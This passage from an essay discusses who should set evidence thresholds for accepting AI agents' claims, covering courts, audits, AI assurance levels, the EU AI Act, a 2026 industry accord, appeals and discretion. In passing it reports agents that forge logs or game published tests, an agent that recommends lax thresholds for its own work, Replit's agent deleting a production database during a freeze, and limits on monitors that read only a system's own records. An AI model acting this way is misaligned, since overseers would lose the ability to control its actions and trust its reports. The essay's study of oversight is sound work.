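When most of the harm falls on other people, someone who answers to them should set at least a minimum threshold. This also helps decide whose losses count. In Ligertwood's burglary example, the jury gave little weight to the harm of a wrongful conviction because the defendant was unemployed and had a bad reputation. A decision-maker who can revalue people's losses case by case can always find a reason to discount someone's. A legislature that sets one standard in advance makes that harder, though a majority can also write a standard that neglects a minority.

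Courts can protect people from a legislature that sets the threshold too low, though this somewhat reduces democratic control. In *Winship*, an elected legislature had allowed judges to find a child guilty on a preponderance of the evidence, and the Supreme Court overruled it. Justice Black objected that the Constitution nowhere mentions reasonable doubt, and his objection was partly about who gets to choose the standard. Judges have good reason to insist on a minimum threshold for AI claims that could deprive people of their liberty, but they are less well placed to choose the threshold for a software update.

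Courts can improve a company's threshold without choosing it, by making the company pay for the harm it causes. If the payments company had to reimburse its customers' $300,000, it would choose a threshold of 0.975 on its own. This approach requires that customers discover the error and that the company can pay, so it works poorly for subtle or catastrophic harm.

No one on the list is well suited to the whole job, so it makes sense to divide it. Technical experts would estimate how likely claims are to be true, bodies that answer to the people at risk would decide how bad each error is, and deployers would apply the resulting thresholds. Douglas doubts that scientists could hand over the value judgments entirely. She argues that outside oversight of those judgments could not simply be added at the end, and that its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. Her argument supports having experts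 disclose their borderline choices, but it doesn't require giving them the final decision.

### Could the AI system propose a threshold?

There is little reason to forbid an AI system to propose a threshold. It may have more information than the engineer about how often similar claims have failed and how long a delay would last. It could also calculate the threshold that follows from different estimates of harm, or point out that a company is using the same threshold for refunds and for deleting records.

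The engineer should treat a threshold proposed by an AI system as another claim that needs evidence. An agent rewarded in training for getting its work accepted may recommend a lower threshold whether or not delay would do harm, so the engineer needs independent evidence of how harmful delay would be. An agent's recommendation of a higher threshold for its own work is more credible, but a model reviewing a rival's work might benefit from recommending a higher one.

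People should also keep the power to approve the change. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that software can do routine checking while people or institutions authorise the standards it applies. They prove that if two runs leave identical records, but the system has drifted from its goal in one of them, no monitor that reads only the system's own records can classify both correctly. Adding more such monitors doesn't help. For example, a log might show that the engineer lowered the threshold to 0.8 last Tuesday. If a faulty or dishonest agent could have written the same entry, only something outside the log, such as the engineer's own signed instruction, can confirm it.

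The other reason is that a company will have to answer for the results even if it lets an agent choose its own threshold. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected the argument.

The threshold can still be adjusted automatically. In Gibbs and colleagues' auditing method, an algorithm moves the threshold to meet an error rate that a person sets.

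### What current arrangements decide

Governments, companies and researchers have recently proposed or created several arrangements for checking AI systems. Most specify who should check but not how much evidence is enough.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At higher levels, auditors see more of the company's internal information, rely less on its word and can be more confident in their conclusions.

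| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | What could still escape the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

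In January, Brundage and colleagues thought that only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second to be achievable by mid-2026 with enough investment, and called the fourth infeasible for now. They recommended the first as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but declined to say much more about which level anyone needs.

The levels mostly describe the quality of the evidence, which corresponds to sensitivity. They don't specify how safe a system must be to pass, so an auditor at the third level could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. The levels also describe confidence in words, such as "highly likely to be true", so one auditor might mean 90% and another at the same level 99%.

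Someone who has chosen a cost of error can use the levels to decide how much to spend. If moving from the first level to the second costs $500,000 more and cuts the chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system by one percentage point, the move is worth paying for if a wrong approval would do more than $50 million of harm.

Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses auditors access to evidence without a good reason, the auditors should draw conclusions against it. This puts the burden of proof on the company and gives it a reason to cooperate, much as Scenario A does for someone seeking to release radioactive material.

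Payment is a harder problem. An auditor's fee should not depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes for more work may still want to please the client. The proposal calls for limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one company, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies, and a public body to oversee the auditors. At the third level, someone other than the audited company has to pay the auditor.

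The US government's agreement with AI companies also relies on auditors. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. On 3 December, the White House announced dates for implementing it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

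The announcement gives a deadline for the standards but not their content. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is open to many interpretations. A standard with a threshold might require the company to stage at least 59 attempts at unauthorised access and detect all of them. If the staged attempts resembled real ones, that would give 95% confidence that the controls miss fewer than 5% of real attempts. But a company could instead adopt a standard that only requires it to monitor access.

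An auditor with no outside threshold to apply may end up checking whether a company followed its own rules, however weak they are. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI audits and could gain from stricter accreditation, but the question is fair.

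Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as Li and colleagues summarise it, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. It doesn't specify whether a doctor should act on an AI diagnosis at 70% or 95% confidence, so a provider could build an excellent oversight screen and still leave the doctor to guess. The Act is right not to set one number for diagnoses, exam marking and job applications, but somebody closer to each use then has to choose a threshold for it.

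Cryptographers recently formed an expert panel to assess an AI developer's claims. Anthropic had found a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind lattice cryptography, a family of methods for protecting data from future quantum computers. It shared its findings with several experts on 16 November 2026. The Cryptography Incident Review Group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) two weeks later. The new group had 21 members, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

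The panel found that the new attack needs vastly more computation against two current US standards than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. It expected the attack to improve soon. It recommended that organisations keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level each application can support and make their systems easy to change.

The panel considered both kinds of error. Someone alarmed by the attack might delay adopting the new standards, but that would prolong reliance on older systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. But the panel described its confidence in words and didn't state how likely a practical attack would have to become before people should abandon the standards. By Jeffrey's reasoning, a probability would also have been useful, because a hospital that must keep records secret for 50 years has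 a different threshold from a shop protecting today's card payments.

### Procedures for setting and changing a threshold

A threshold chosen before the claims arrive is harder to bend. Suppose the written rule accepts scores above 1.64, which lets through 5% of false claims in the bell-curve model. If the engineer accepts any score above 1.2 when a manager is waiting, 11.5% of false claims get through in those cases. Mathematicians had published their four tests for Lean proofs before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, so nobody could suspect them of choosing tests to suit the result.

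If a company publishes the exact tests an agent must pass, the agent may learn to pass them without doing the work well. Brundage and colleagues want to protect audit criteria from gaming and to stop companies from watching or influencing their auditors' tests. The company can publish the threshold and the kinds of evidence it wants while keeping the test cases secret.

The company should also publish the costs it assumed. Rudner thought science becomes more objective when scientists are precise about their value judgments, and the same is true of an overseer. Customers who see only "90% confidence required" can't tell whether that threshold is reasonable. If they see that the company counted $90,000 for a faulty release and nothing for overdraft fees, they can point out that the fees are missing. Precise figures can make guesses look more reliable than they are, so the company should publish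 a range when it is unsure.

#### Reversible and irreversible acts

Different actions may need different approvers as well as different thresholds. An agent's operator could approve a change that the company can undo in a minute, while deleting payment records might need approval from someone accountable for customers' losses. Li and colleagues cite Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database without permission during a freeze on code changes, and conclude that checks should come before irreversible actions.

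They also calculate how far apart checks can be. If each unit of work, such as one cycle of editing and testing, is right with probability at least p, and the overseer wants a stretch of work to be entirely right with probability at least τ, then the longest stretch between checks is

ln τ / ln p

rounded down to a whole number. If p is 0.95 and τ is 0.5, the agent can work for 13 units between checks. If τ is 0.9, it can work for only two. The formula therefore needs a threshold too, and someone has to choose it.

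Frequent checks are not always better. In Li and colleagues' example of a task with 100 units, each check corrects 99% of the faulty work that reaches it. With eight checks along the way, there is up to a 3.8% chance that at least one leaves an error in place, compared with no more than 1% for a single check at the end. The single check might be enough if the company could undo every mistake, but it can't restore a database that the agent deleted halfway through.

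#### Auditing rejected claims

An overseer who audits only accepted claims will find reasons to be stricter but none to be more lenient. Re-checking a random sample of rejected claims is therefore important too.

The most useful rejections to re-check are those that only just failed. If the threshold is right for the payments company, about 90% of the claims close to it should be true. Suppose the engineer re-checks 100 claims that fell just below it and finds that 97 were true. A result that high would occur less than 1% of the time if the real share were 90%, so the threshold is probably too strict. Rejecting these claims costs an average of $9,700 each, while accepting them would cost $2,700. The share of true claims among all rejections would be less informative, because it includes claims that nobody would want to accept.

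If a company declines to deploy a medical system, a limited trial can help show whether that was a mistake, provided the trial is safe enough to run.

#### Appeals

An appeal can correct a false rejection, but it also gives a false claim a second chance to be accepted. In the bell-curve model with a d′ of 2 and a 5% cap on false acceptances, the engineer accepts 64% of true claims. If every rejected claim gets one appeal, with fresh evidence of the same quality, 87% of true claims eventually pass, but the false acceptance rate rises from 5% to 9.75%.

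The engineer can keep the total at 5% by capping each stage at about 2.5%. The two stages together then accept 77% of true claims, still well above 64%. The improvement comes from the new evidence. An appeal that only repeats the original argument to a more sympathetic person adds none, so the claimant should have to bring a new test or point to a specific mistake.

People harmed by an accepted claim also need a way to appeal. If an agent's report leads the company to close a customer's account, the customer should be able to see the evidence and have a person review it. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for audits. Companies could correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and an independent mediator would settle disputes over access.

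#### Scheduled revision

A threshold can become wrong if the company starts handling larger refunds or a new version of the agent writes more convincing false reports. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusion should lapse or lose its status when the facts behind it change, for example when a company alters the model or its safety settings. They note that there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count.

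The payments company could review its threshold every six months and after any serious incident or major update to the agent. If reviews happen on a regular date, no particular release depends on the answer. Someone who proposes a lower threshold on the day of a delayed launch may have a good argument, but it is hard to separate from their wish to launch. Between reviews, the engineer could raise the threshold alone in an emergency but would need someone else's approval to lower it. The reverse should apply to the threshold for acting on warnings, because raising that one is the riskier change.

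### Discretion and fixed numbers

With a fixed numerical threshold, similar claims need the same amount of evidence, and outsiders can check whether the overseer applied the threshold. Fixed thresholds work best when there are many similar claims and a good record of which ones proved true, as at a company that releases hundreds of small patches a week.

The case for discretion is strongest when a claim is unusual. A formula based on ordinary patches may give a 96% probability to a patch that changes how the company identifies its customers, because nothing in the record resembles it. An experienced engineer might see the danger immediately. People who focus on numbers can also overlook what the numbers don't measure, such as whether the same customers keep bearing the losses. Courts have for centuries expressed their standards of proof in words rather than numbers. Brundage and colleagues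 want auditors to follow a standard process but remain free to choose their methods and pursue unexpected problems.

An engineer who is allowed to depart from the threshold can also give in to pressure, and may remember mainly the exceptions that turned out well. The experiments on people overseeing AI give little reason to trust engineers' discretion, since participants often overruled the AI when it was right and followed it when it was wrong.

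The company can combine the two by using a number as the default and letting the engineer depart from it with a written reason, then checking whether the exceptions help. Suppose that in one year the engineer accepts 40 patches that scored below 0.9. If 38 prove sound, the engineer probably noticed something that isn't reflected in the score, and the company should try to add it. If only 30 do, those patches cost the company about $600,000 more than rejecting them would have, and the engineer should have less freedom to make exceptions. Chance could explain part of the difference with only 40 patches, so the company should keep counting before drawing a firm conclusion. It can't run this test for decisions too rare to build up a record, such as whether to release a much more capable AI model, so written reasons that outsiders can examine are more important for those decisions.
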